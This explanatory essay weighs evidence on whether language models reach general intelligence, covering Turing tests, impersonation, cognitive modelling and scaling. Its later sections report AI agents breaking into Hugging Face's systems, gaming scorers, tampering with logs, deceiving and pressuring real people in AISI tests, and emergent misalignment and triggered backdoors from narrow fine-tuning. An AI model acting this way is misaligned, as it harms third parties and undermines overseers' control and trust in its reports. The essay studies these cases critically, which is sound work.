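Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a keyword-matching program from 1966, to check whether the interrogators were just guessing. If they had been, every system would have scored about 50%, and a model could have "passed" without fooling anyone. ELIZA scored well below 50% in both groups, so the interrogators could tell a person from a poor imitation.

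Even so, interrogators chose ELIZA over a real person in almost a quarter of its games. Critics of the Turing test have long worried about this ELIZA effect, the habit of crediting a simple program with human qualities. The effect can't explain all of GPT-4.5's success, since both models with a persona did significantly better than ELIZA. It may not fully explain ELIZA's success either. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to, including one who said they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

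GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA on the test, though it can write computer programs and ELIZA can only rearrange what the user types, so the test does not measure intelligence. Most interrogators weren't trying to measure it either. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Jones and Bergen found that a witness's ignorance was one of the more reliable signs of a human, and their persona prompt told the model not to pretend to know much, so a model had to hide much of its ability to pass as human.

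Jones and Bergen think it makes no real difference whether the writer of the persona prompt deserves the credit, since a developer could train a model to behave that way without a prompt. The prompt also describes a character in only a few lines and leaves the model to work out what he would say. However, the researchers chose this prompt and these models after trying five prompts and seven models, so the 73% is close to the best they could get in 2025, not a typical result.

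A score above 50% means that the character GPT-4.5 played matched the interrogators' idea of a person better than the real participants did, not that GPT-4.5 is more human than humans. Research experience with language models and daily use of chatbots gave interrogators no consistent advantage. Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre or typed "ignore all previous instructions", but few tried this.

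### Passing for a friend

Imitating a particular person should be harder, especially in front of people who know him. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to impersonate the lead author. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro without further training. Its prompt contained his scores on a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, the system also retrieved 50 relevant extracts from an archive of 434,085 messages that he and his contacts exchanged over about ten years.

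The interrogators were 20 of his friends and colleagues, who had known him for two to thirteen years. They spent up to ten minutes discussing an invented problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. In ten games, the system and one of his friends both pretended to be him, and interrogators picked the system seven times. In twenty games, the system played against the man himself, and interrogators correctly picked him thirteen times.

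These samples are too small to show much. Ten coin tosses split seven to three or more unevenly about a third of the time, and twenty split thirteen to seven or more unevenly about a quarter of the time. Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge this and present the results as a first trial of the method.

When the researchers played the game with groups of three friends and no AI, interrogators identified the right person in only 17 of 30 games, which is also compatible with guessing. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA to show that their interrogators could spot a bad imitation, but this study had no deliberately weak impostor. The system may therefore have been convincing, or people may be unable to recognise a friend from ten minutes of typed conversation.

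The interviews afterwards are more informative. Fourteen of the 20 participants said they had not suspected that any player was an AI. Those who noticed something wrong usually thought the style was overdone, with too many emojis and "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. One friend called the system incompetent and found it suspicious that it didn't reply to the insult, because the man it was imitating would have pushed back. When the author mentioned New Orleans, where he and a friend had been to a bachelor party, the system received the message but made no use of it. It imitated how he writes much better than how he behaves towards his friends.

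### Predicting what people choose

Psychologists have a more demanding use for imitation: they want a model that makes the same choices as people in experiments, including the bad ones. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) point out that most existing models of the mind cover only one kind of task, so a good theory of how people choose between gambles doesn't explain how they learn or plan. Their model, Centaur, is meant to cover any task an experimenter can describe in words.

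The researchers started with Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, and wrote out the results of 160 psychology experiments as text. This collection, Psych-101, contains over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, so the model's input includes the instructions, the options and everything that person has chosen so far. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama to predict the next choice by training a small number of additional parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged.

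Centaur predicted the choices of people whose data it had not seen better than models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. The researchers reported that it also predicted choices well in experiments that differed from those in the training data, some only in their story, others in the structure of the task, and others in their whole subject. After fine-tuning, the model's internal activity corresponded more closely to brain scans of people doing some of the tasks.

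In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) welcome the data but deny that Centaur is a step towards a theory of the mind, calling it a model of behaviour "sans cognition". Their best argument is that a theory has to rule something out. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes. But Centaur would probably learn that pattern just as well if it were fine-tuned on invented data that showed it, so its success on real data doesn't explain why people forget.

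They also object that Centaur and the human participants didn't do the same experiments. In a Go/No-Go task, people see a series of signals, press a button for most of them and have to stop themselves for a few. Centaur gets a written description, which doesn't create the physical urge to press that people have to resist. Nobody had given the text version to people to see whether they would respond the same way.

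Another of their complaints is weaker. They note that the model has 7,000 parameters for every choice in the data, which suggests it could simply memorise the choices. But the researchers trained only a small fraction of those parameters, and memorising one person's choices isn't enough to predict somebody else's.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use the term "ascription fallacy" for the general mistake of concluding that a machine gets its results the way humans do because the results match. Many different mechanisms can produce the same answers, and Centaur's training rewarded it only for the answers.

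They tested this on the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to a particular second choice and the rewards keep changing. They gave other language models a description of how the task works, without training them on it. These models matched people's behaviour about as well as Centaur, and in some comparisons the difference was not statistically significant. Models without the fine-tuning also matched the brain scans closely. So Centaur's match to behaviour and brain scans is not good evidence that fine-tuning gave it something like a human mind.

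The same finding makes it harder to play down language models in general. Centaur was trained on ten million human choices. Without that training, the other models could predict how people would behave in an experiment nearly as well from a description of it. That ability is useful for understanding people, or for manipulating them.

### Inferring intelligence from behaviour

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four researchers at the University of California San Diego, answer yes in their *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They use the broad definition of general intelligence, competence at almost all human cognitive tasks. They argue that we judge whether other people understand from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that the evidence adds up even though no single test is decisive. They think we should infer intelligence from behaviour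 in machines the same way.

Johnson, who described the essay for the university, sets out its three levels of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what a Turing test demands. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals in school olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is superhuman and includes revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think current models have reached the first two, and that the third can't be a requirement because hardly any humans meet it.

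Chen and colleagues then answer several objections from critics. One is that intelligence needs a body. They reply that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Another is that models act only when given a task. They reply that an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never spoke first. A third is that models need vast amounts of data, while children learn a concept from a few examples. Chen and colleagues compare two chess masters who now play equally well, though one took ten years to reach that level and the other took one.

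The chess example is less convincing for general intelligence than for chess. If both players had to learn an unfamiliar game by next week, most people would bet on the fast learner. Chollet's definition of intelligence depends mostly on how many examples a system needs to learn.

Philosophers pointed out other weaknesses in the essay in comments on a Daily Nous blog post about it, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then reject the demand for a body as biased towards humans. Will Conner thought the oracle example missed the point of the objection about autonomy. On the view he had in mind, a generally intelligent system has to form new goals when its situation changes and adapt as it pursues them, which an oracle never needs to do.

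Gary Marcus and two colleagues also replied in Nature. Marcus's *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that Chen and colleagues confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility. A preprint on the same theme, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, accepts that models have solved some open problems in mathematics but still rejects the conclusion. By this stage the two sides agree about much of what models can do but disagree about what it is evidence for.

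### Look-up tables and black boxes

The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a more basic objection on Daily Nous. An enormous table listing a good reply to every possible conversation would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent, so intelligence can't consist of intelligent behaviour. He thinks we are right to demand more from a machine that solves a problem than from a person who does, because we already know that the person has a brain like ours and that engineers built the machine to produce such answers.

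No such table could exist. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of just 100 tokens, and the visible universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Maudlin replies that this is beside the point, because the table shows what is possible in principle. He is right that behaviour never strictly proves intelligence. But we judge real systems by probabilities, and the table's impossible size matters to those. A real model is far too small to store a reply to everything, so if it replies well to most of what people type, it must produce those replies in some more compact way. Maudlin thinks language models show that an unintelligent system can do this without being larger than the universe, but that assumes they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

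In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that human minds, unlike language models, are a black box. We explain people's clever behaviour by intelligence because we don't fully understand how their minds work and have no other explanation. For language models, he says, we do have another explanation, which is that developers optimised them statistically to predict tokens. He doesn't rule out artificial general intelligence, but he would believe in it only if a system behaved in ways that its known mechanism couldn't fully explain.

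This sets a standard that nothing can meet. Any working machine has a mechanism that fully accounts for what it does, and presumably so does a brain. If neuroscientists fully explained the brain, we wouldn't conclude that people had never been intelligent.

Vannacci also conflates the procedure that makes a model with the mechanism inside it. Developers know the training procedure completely, but knowing that a model predicts tokens doesn't explain why it can add in base 10 and not in base 9. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature essay, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". He thinks this gap matters more as the systems become more capable.

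*Turing cycles*, a short blog post, suggests that the question is badly posed because human-level intelligence is a collection of loosely related abilities, so a system can have it in one sense and lack it in another. That view fits the evidence better than a plain yes or no. It also means that anyone arguing for concern should say which abilities their argument depends on.

### Stochastic parrots

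A 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others gave the best-known sceptical description of language models. It called such a model a "stochastic parrot" (stochastic means governed by chance) because the model strings together pieces of language according to how often they occur together in its training text, "without any reference to meaning". On this view the meaning comes from readers, who can't help seeing a mind behind fluent sentences, which is the ELIZA effect again with a much better program.

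The phrase covers two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that a model trained only on words can't know what they refer to. The second is that such a model can only recombine its training text, and so must fail on anything truly new. Experiments can test the second claim, and GPT-4's new combinations of skills are already evidence against it, as are OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts if they hold up. The first claim depends on what one thinks meaning is, so a model's performance is unlikely to settle it.

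Some defenders state the second claim more carefully, saying that models interpolate between examples they have seen but can't extrapolate beyond them. Philosophers argued about this in the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), where one commenter accepted the claim but added that most of what humans do, including in science, is interpolation too.

Another commenter doubted that the distinction still means much for a model of this kind. If each feature of a new case independently has a 90% chance of falling within the range of earlier examples, a case with two features falls within the range on both 81% of the time. With 100 features, only about one case in 38,000 falls within the range on all of them. Text has a huge number of features, so almost every new sentence counts as extrapolation in this sense, yet models handle most new sentences well.

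Another comment on the same blog is a better example of what a model may miss by learning from text. The commenter says law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Judges leave some of their actual reasons out of their written opinions. A model that has read every opinion still hasn't seen those reasons, though a good lawyer with years in court may have a fair idea of them.

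### Is human level a ceiling?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about advanced AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that learning by imitating human text doesn't limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote it. His main point is that predicting what someone will write can be much harder than writing it.

His simplest example is a list where each line gives a number followed by its two prime factors, such as 8,633, 89 and 97. The person who made the list picked two primes and multiplied them. Someone predicting the line from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factor it, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time for numbers with hundreds of digits. The same applies to text that reports real events. A scientist can write the results section of a paper after doing the experiment, but a perfect predictor would have to know how the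 experiment came out.

Even predicting a mistake can take more knowledge than making it. Knowing both the right answer and a particular pupil's habits helps in predicting that the pupil will write 7 × 8 = 54, but the pupil can write it without knowing either. Yudkowsky concludes that the task developers train these models on is harder than being a human.

One commenter accepts that there is no ceiling but disputes the reasoning. Human brains also try to predict what they will see and hear next, the commenter argues, and that task has no upper limit of difficulty either. It hasn't made anyone all-knowing, because brains have limited resources and use them where they help most. Likewise, a model with limited resources won't learn to factor enormous numbers just because that would lower its loss on a few lists. The commenter adds that people would love to predict winning lottery numbers, but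 that this is not evidence of what they can do.

Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to refute the claim that imitation can't produce anything smarter than the people who wrote the text. The commenter agreed that the claim is wrong. The training target therefore doesn't limit a model to human level, though it doesn't guarantee that the model will go further.

The commenter thinks models are already superhuman in breadth, because they have to predict the writing of all humanity, which no single person could do. A clear example of superhuman depth is harder to find, because the strongest mathematical results come from models with extensive post-training and so don't show how far prediction alone would go. This hardly matters in practice, since developers don't stop at prediction, and starting from human text has evidently not limited their models to the level of an ordinary human mathematician.

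### Concern without a human-like mind

If predicting people is a different job from being a person, a model that acts like a person may work quite differently inside. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop this idea in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar and can play any of them on request. She doesn't get drunk herself, because that would make her worse at her job.

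The analogy is persuasive for drunkenness but may not apply to everything. The commenter on Yudkowsky's earlier essay observed that the easiest way to predict someone's systematic errors is often to copy the process that produces them. Some parts of a model could therefore be quite human-like and others not at all. GPT-4's failures with ciphers don't look human-like, because it wrote a fluent sentence about the apocalypse when it couldn't decode a message, while a person would usually produce gibberish or give up.

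A program that imitates people can do many kinds of harm, whatever it shows about intelligence. Jones and Bergen worry about "counterfeit people", a phrase they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and say that the danger exists whether or not passing the test requires intelligence. A fraudster who wants to empty someone's bank account only needs a program that can pass for a relative for a few minutes. Wellyanto and colleagues built their impersonator with no special hardware, from a message archive, a personality test and a self-description. The man it imitated supplied the last two willingly, but a determined stranger could probably guess at both. We learn little about how birds fly from an aeroplane, as Da Pelo and colleagues note, but aeroplanes still disturb people who live under a flight path.

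So justifying concern requires only competent behaviour, not human-like processes. But the sceptics are right that how a system works affects how far its competence extends. If a model gets through a five-minute chat by being brief and vague, we can't infer that it could run a six-month fraud, let alone do most of the jobs in a company. Turing tests are good evidence that models can briefly deceive strangers, but very weak evidence about general AI.

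Doubting that a model's human-like behavior comes from human-like processes can also increase the worry. We expect a colleague who has been honest for years to stay honest in a new situation, partly because we know roughly what honest people are like. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model trained on nothing but kind text would speak kindly, but that the kindness "wouldn't be real". They are more confident than anyone can justify, since nobody can yet read a model's motives reliably. But if they might be right, pleasant conversation is weak evidence of what the same model will do when it has tools, a goal and a reason to cheat.

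## Behaviour that developers did not ask for

Training shapes what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. A developer who can't list a model's abilities in advance may not know its tendencies either, and a harmful tendency can do damage even in a system far short of general AI. Researchers have produced such tendencies in controlled experiments, and in 2026 several organisations found that agents (models that use tools and work through many steps towards a goal) had done things during tests that nobody had asked for.

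### A narrow lesson that spread

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. Each answer contained only code with a security flaw, and no warning to the user. When given new programming requests, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave harmful advice in reply to innocent questions, although the fine-tuning examples dealt only with code.

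To measure the effect, the researchers asked eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. An ordinary copy of GPT-4o rated each answer for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful in a way its developers never intended. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. With GPT-4.1, a later model, the rate was about 50%, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

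Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They compared several kinds of fine-tuning to find out what causes it:

| What the model practised | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Giving insecure code to a user who had asked for ordinary help | about 20% misaligned |
| Giving the same code to a user who had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class | no similar effect |
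| Giving secure code | no similar effect |
| Complying with harmful requests | no similar effect |

The second row is the most informative because it uses the same code as the first and changes only the request. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the intent behind the answers, which is malicious when someone slips a security flaw into a stranger's program but helpful when they supply one for a lesson on security.

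The model trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a tester who relied on such requests could easily have judged it safe. The researchers also made versions that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word.

Fine-tuning on numbers instead of code also produced misaligned answers. The team told GPT-4o to be evil, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned models on 14,927 of the results with the instruction removed. The sequences often included numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers most often when a question was laid out like the training examples. In the programming experiment, asking for an answer in the form of Python code made misaligned answers more common, even from models that had seemed fine when asked normally.

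Removing suspicious numbers from training data doesn't necessarily make it safe. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code wrote number sequences, and the researchers deleted every sequence that contained a suspicious number. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, even though a developer reading them would have found only harmless-looking numbers.

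Betley and colleagues use "emergent" much as Wei and colleagues do, for behaviour that is unexpected and appears only in larger or more capable models. The result did surprise people who work on this kind of problem, but the effect fits the description less well on size. Although it gets stronger with size in most model families, others have since found it in chat models with half a billion parameters, a third as many as GPT-2. Models that small are nowhere near general AI, so the effect can't be a sign of general intelligence.

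### Why it spreads, and how to reduce it

One explanation is that a model has something like a set of characters it can play, and that training it to write sabotaged code strengthens a malicious one. Several research groups have found evidence for this inside the models. One team used sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's internal activity into recognisable features, and found a "toxic persona" feature. Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active in conversations unrelated to code. Other researchers found directions in the internal activity that they could add or subtract to make a model more or less misaligned. One would expect roughly this from a system that learned to predict every sort of author, including malicious ones.

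A very small change to a model can produce the effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that earlier researchers did so with a single rank-1 adapter, about the smallest add-on used for fine-tuning.

Another possible explanation was that companies' own safety training causes the problem by teaching a model what bad behaviour looks like. Betley and colleagues tested this on a version of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had not been post-trained. It also became misaligned, and at a higher rate than the post-trained version. They warn against reading much into that difference, because the model without post-training answered everything with code. They therefore had to put their questions inside a programming task, where an answer such as a pop-up message saying "join my cult" could count as either insecure code or misalignment.

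The effect is also partly predictable. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that it varies a lot from question to question, and that a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning could predict its scores afterwards. This helps a developer who already suspects a problem and has written questions to look for it.

Developers have several ways to reduce the effect. In one study that Betley and colleagues summarise, misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the training examples were insecure code, and a little further training on good examples notably reduced it, even when those examples came from another field. Suppressing the harmful direction inside the model during fine-tuning also works fairly well. Stopping the training early does not seem to solve the problem.

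These results suggest that a few flawed programs in a large training set are unlikely to turn a model malicious. Another reason for caution is that most of the harmful training data came from language models. When one team used wrong answers written by people, the misaligned models also tended to become incoherent. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may not predict whether a model would cause harm in practice, and a model that says it would enslave humanity hasn't tried to do so. But the experiment shows that a developer who trains a model in one narrow behaviour can change its character broadly, and that a standard safety test can miss the change.

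### Cheating that training rewards

Few developers would deliberately train a model on sabotaged code, but it is much easier to reward a model for cheating by mistake. In reinforcement learning, when a program scores the model's work, a model that fools the program gets the same reward as one that does the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is easy to explain, since the developer rewarded passing the check and the model learned to do that.

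Cheating is more worrying if it leads a model to misbehave in other ways. Taylor and colleagues (2025), cited by Betley and colleagues, found that models trained to cheat on harmless tasks became misaligned more broadly. Anthropic also reported in November 2025 that a model that learns to cheat on its tasks can start to misbehave more broadly. Some of the scoring programs in companies' practice environments probably have loopholes. If these findings hold for training in those environments, a loophole in a programming exercise could affect how a model behaves on unrelated tasks.

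### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI going through the records.

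OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 later took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had neither built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour nor trained only to be helpful. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with the filters that normally block its use for hacking switched off.

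The test pushed the agents towards cheating. Each had to break into a program using one specified flaw, and the test's designers estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40% of the programs. Many agents concluded that their task was impossible and started looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and 97 had apparently hoped to learn about the scorer. They didn't need to, because they had already worked out answers that would have earned full marks. They wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained those answers.

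The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the task. One agent noted this, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it would be social engineering (tricking people into giving access). In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

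At least a fifth of the agents also showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and some succeeded in small trials. Their stated aim was to fool the scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they intended to hide their actions from people. Tampering could still mislead the people who supervise agents, because they rely on the same records.

The share of agents that took part depends on which agents one counts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of the total. But most of the others may never have seen the messages. Of the 533 agents already using the message board when the attack got going, over 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly. The overall share may therefore be low more because most agents had no opportunity to join than because they held back.

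OpenAI describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. In its August technical report, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the company called them "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations." On this view, ordinary reward for success explains what happened. Developers train agents to finish difficult tasks, and very persistent agents will try things that their developers would have ruled out if they had thought of them.

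That explains the interest in the scorer quite well, but it explains less fully why some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. If that is the reason, the agents combined cooperation and persistence, both of which OpenAI wanted, in a way it did not intend.

Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to check how the behaviour arose in training, because the agreed scope of METR's investigation excluded that question. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had wanted investigators to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the policy specialist Peter Wildeford, who said the public would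 be furious if a manufacturer limited a plane crash investigation in this way.

METR's account also has weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though some of the attacking agents ran on the same model. It made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and may have made the agents' teamwork sound more impressive than it was. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went further and called the groups of agents "civilizations", and Fortune reports that critics accused him of drawing attention away from OpenAI's responsibility. The criticism was reasonable, because agents trained on human writing will write about peers and sacrifice, and 700 of them attacked a company whether or not they feel loyalty.

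The attack required a lot of skill, but only at the kind of work the test covered, so we can't tell from it whether the same agents could manage a warehouse or teach a class.

### The British tests

Later the same month, something similar happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran a computer-security challenge in a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

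In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because somebody was vigilant.

The overall rate of 10 in 122 runs (8%) combines very different rates for different models. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so its rate was one in 35 (3%), and Mythos 5 must account for the other nine runs, out of its 43 (21%). The other five models took no such action in 44 runs. These figures are uncertain because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one long line of activity by one agent, and later agents found and reused things that earlier ones had left behind.

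AISI acknowledges its own part in this. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed this instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules. That mistake doesn't explain everything, because some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that the agents didn't escape from anything, since they already had internet access.

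The security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" (Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*), presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. The name fits AISI's explanation that the agent did all this to complete its task. AISI hadn't asked the agent to lie to a stranger; the deception came from the agent's search for a way to solve the challenge. The evidence for general intelligence is again weak, because the agent was pursuing a single computer-security task and its most ambitious deception failed.

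### Are the tests to blame?

Anthropic has also disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security tests. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, an opinion piece by a manager at the security company Forescout, says that in some of the year's incidents a configuration error gave the models internet access while their instructions described a simulation. If an agent believes its target is fictional, its attack doesn't show that it would knowingly attack a real one. AISI reports mixed evidence about when its own agent understood that its actions were real, and can't say when this happened.

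Testers have sometimes come close to inviting misbehaviour. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a second-hand account in Russian, describes an experiment in October by the research company Trajectory Labs. The company asked agents for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that didn't exist and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. About 40 agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, and some posed as its staff. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this. The testers hadn't asked for an intrusion, but their instructions ruled out giving up, which was the sensible response.

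So these incidents are poor evidence of how often agents misbehave in everyday use, but better evidence that developers didn't know what their agents would do. OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic had all set up tests assuming the agents would stay within them.

Some unwanted behaviour has appeared outside such tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's pre-release tests had not caught, and OpenAI suspended access while it wrote new tests and added monitoring. This weakens the objection that testing before release gives developers enough control, although OpenAI did notice the problem and respond before a wider release.

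In November, OpenAI disclosed a case that is harder to attribute to persistence. The Hindustan Times reports that an agent whose context had been reset wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI is uncertain of the cause, but thinks the behaviour might be a side effect of safety training that teaches its models to resist prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text for a model to read.

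## Whether broad ability is a step towards general AI

A language model that can break into a company's computers may still be unable to run the company. Later models may gain the missing abilities through more of the same training, or those abilities may require something that nobody has invented yet.

### Two views of the path

Branwen thinks scaling up existing methods is probably enough to produce general AI. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after GPT-3 came out in 2020, he describes a "strong scaling hypothesis", which says that once engineers have a design that works at any size, they can train ever larger networks on ever more varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data. He compares this to the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain. He contrasts the strong hypothesis with a weak one,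 which he attributes to the AI company DeepMind. On that view, size matters, but researchers still have to find the right algorithm for each part of a mind.

Branwen argues that the last small gains in prediction require most of what we call intelligence. He measures prediction error in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. A model that knows only how common each letter is has an error of about 5 bits, and one that writes a few human-sounding sentences has an error of between 1 and 2. People have an error of about 0.7. The small remaining gap contains the interesting mistakes, such as forgetting that a character has died. Picking "he" or "she" at random, instead of always getting it right, adds less than 0.02 bits per character to a model's error.

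He also cautioned that although near-perfect prediction might require intelligence, a real model might never predict that well. It might need more text than exists, or it might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. He had found the argument unconvincing for years, but changed his mind because GPT-3 kept improving with size at about the rate that smaller models had suggested.

The opposing view is older than language models. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) revives the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's complaint about the "first-step fallacy", a term he borrowed from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that AI research moves along a continuum with general AI at the end, so that any improvement counts as progress towards it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing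 on the moon. Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps include the chess computer Deep Blue and GPT-3. She thinks the usual obstacle is common sense, which people use so easily that they don't notice how much they have.

General AI may be achievable even if treating broad ability as a step towards it is a first-step fallacy. Mitchell says that researchers still disagree about whether bigger networks and more data could produce real understanding.

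Both views predict rising scores on tasks that models already do fairly well, so those scores can't settle the dispute. The views differ about the abilities that lag behind. If the strong scaling hypothesis is right, enlarging a model and its training without changing the method should improve the weak abilities too, including ones that nobody trained for. If scaling current methods can't lead to general AI, some abilities should stay flat at every size until somebody adds a new method. Companies don't publish experiments that isolate the effect of scale on their leading models. They change the size, the data, the post-training and the harness more or less at once, so the evidence is indirect.

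### Measuring ability in hours

The best-known evidence of steady progress comes from METR, the group that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed measuring a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where the length is the time a skilled person needs. METR now does this as follows:

1. It pays professionals in software, machine learning or computer security to do a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
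2. It has the model attempt each task six times.
3. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
4. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, called the 50% time horizon.

The curve can be written as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its horizon at 80% success as 4 hours, which fits a curve with $h = 16$ hours and $\beta = 1$. On that curve, the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks of under ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

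| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested in March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The values up to Opus 4.5 come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), the January release of the measure. In March, METR corrected a calculation error that had made recent models look up to 20% better than they were. Even so, the time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours in three years, which is about eight doublings, or one every four and a half months. The average since 2019 is closer to one every six and a half months.

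The faster pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, attributes it to reinforcement learning, for which companies had previously used very little computing power. They could increase that amount very quickly for a while, but not once it made up a large share of the total. The post predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, though its median estimate is still three years until general AI.

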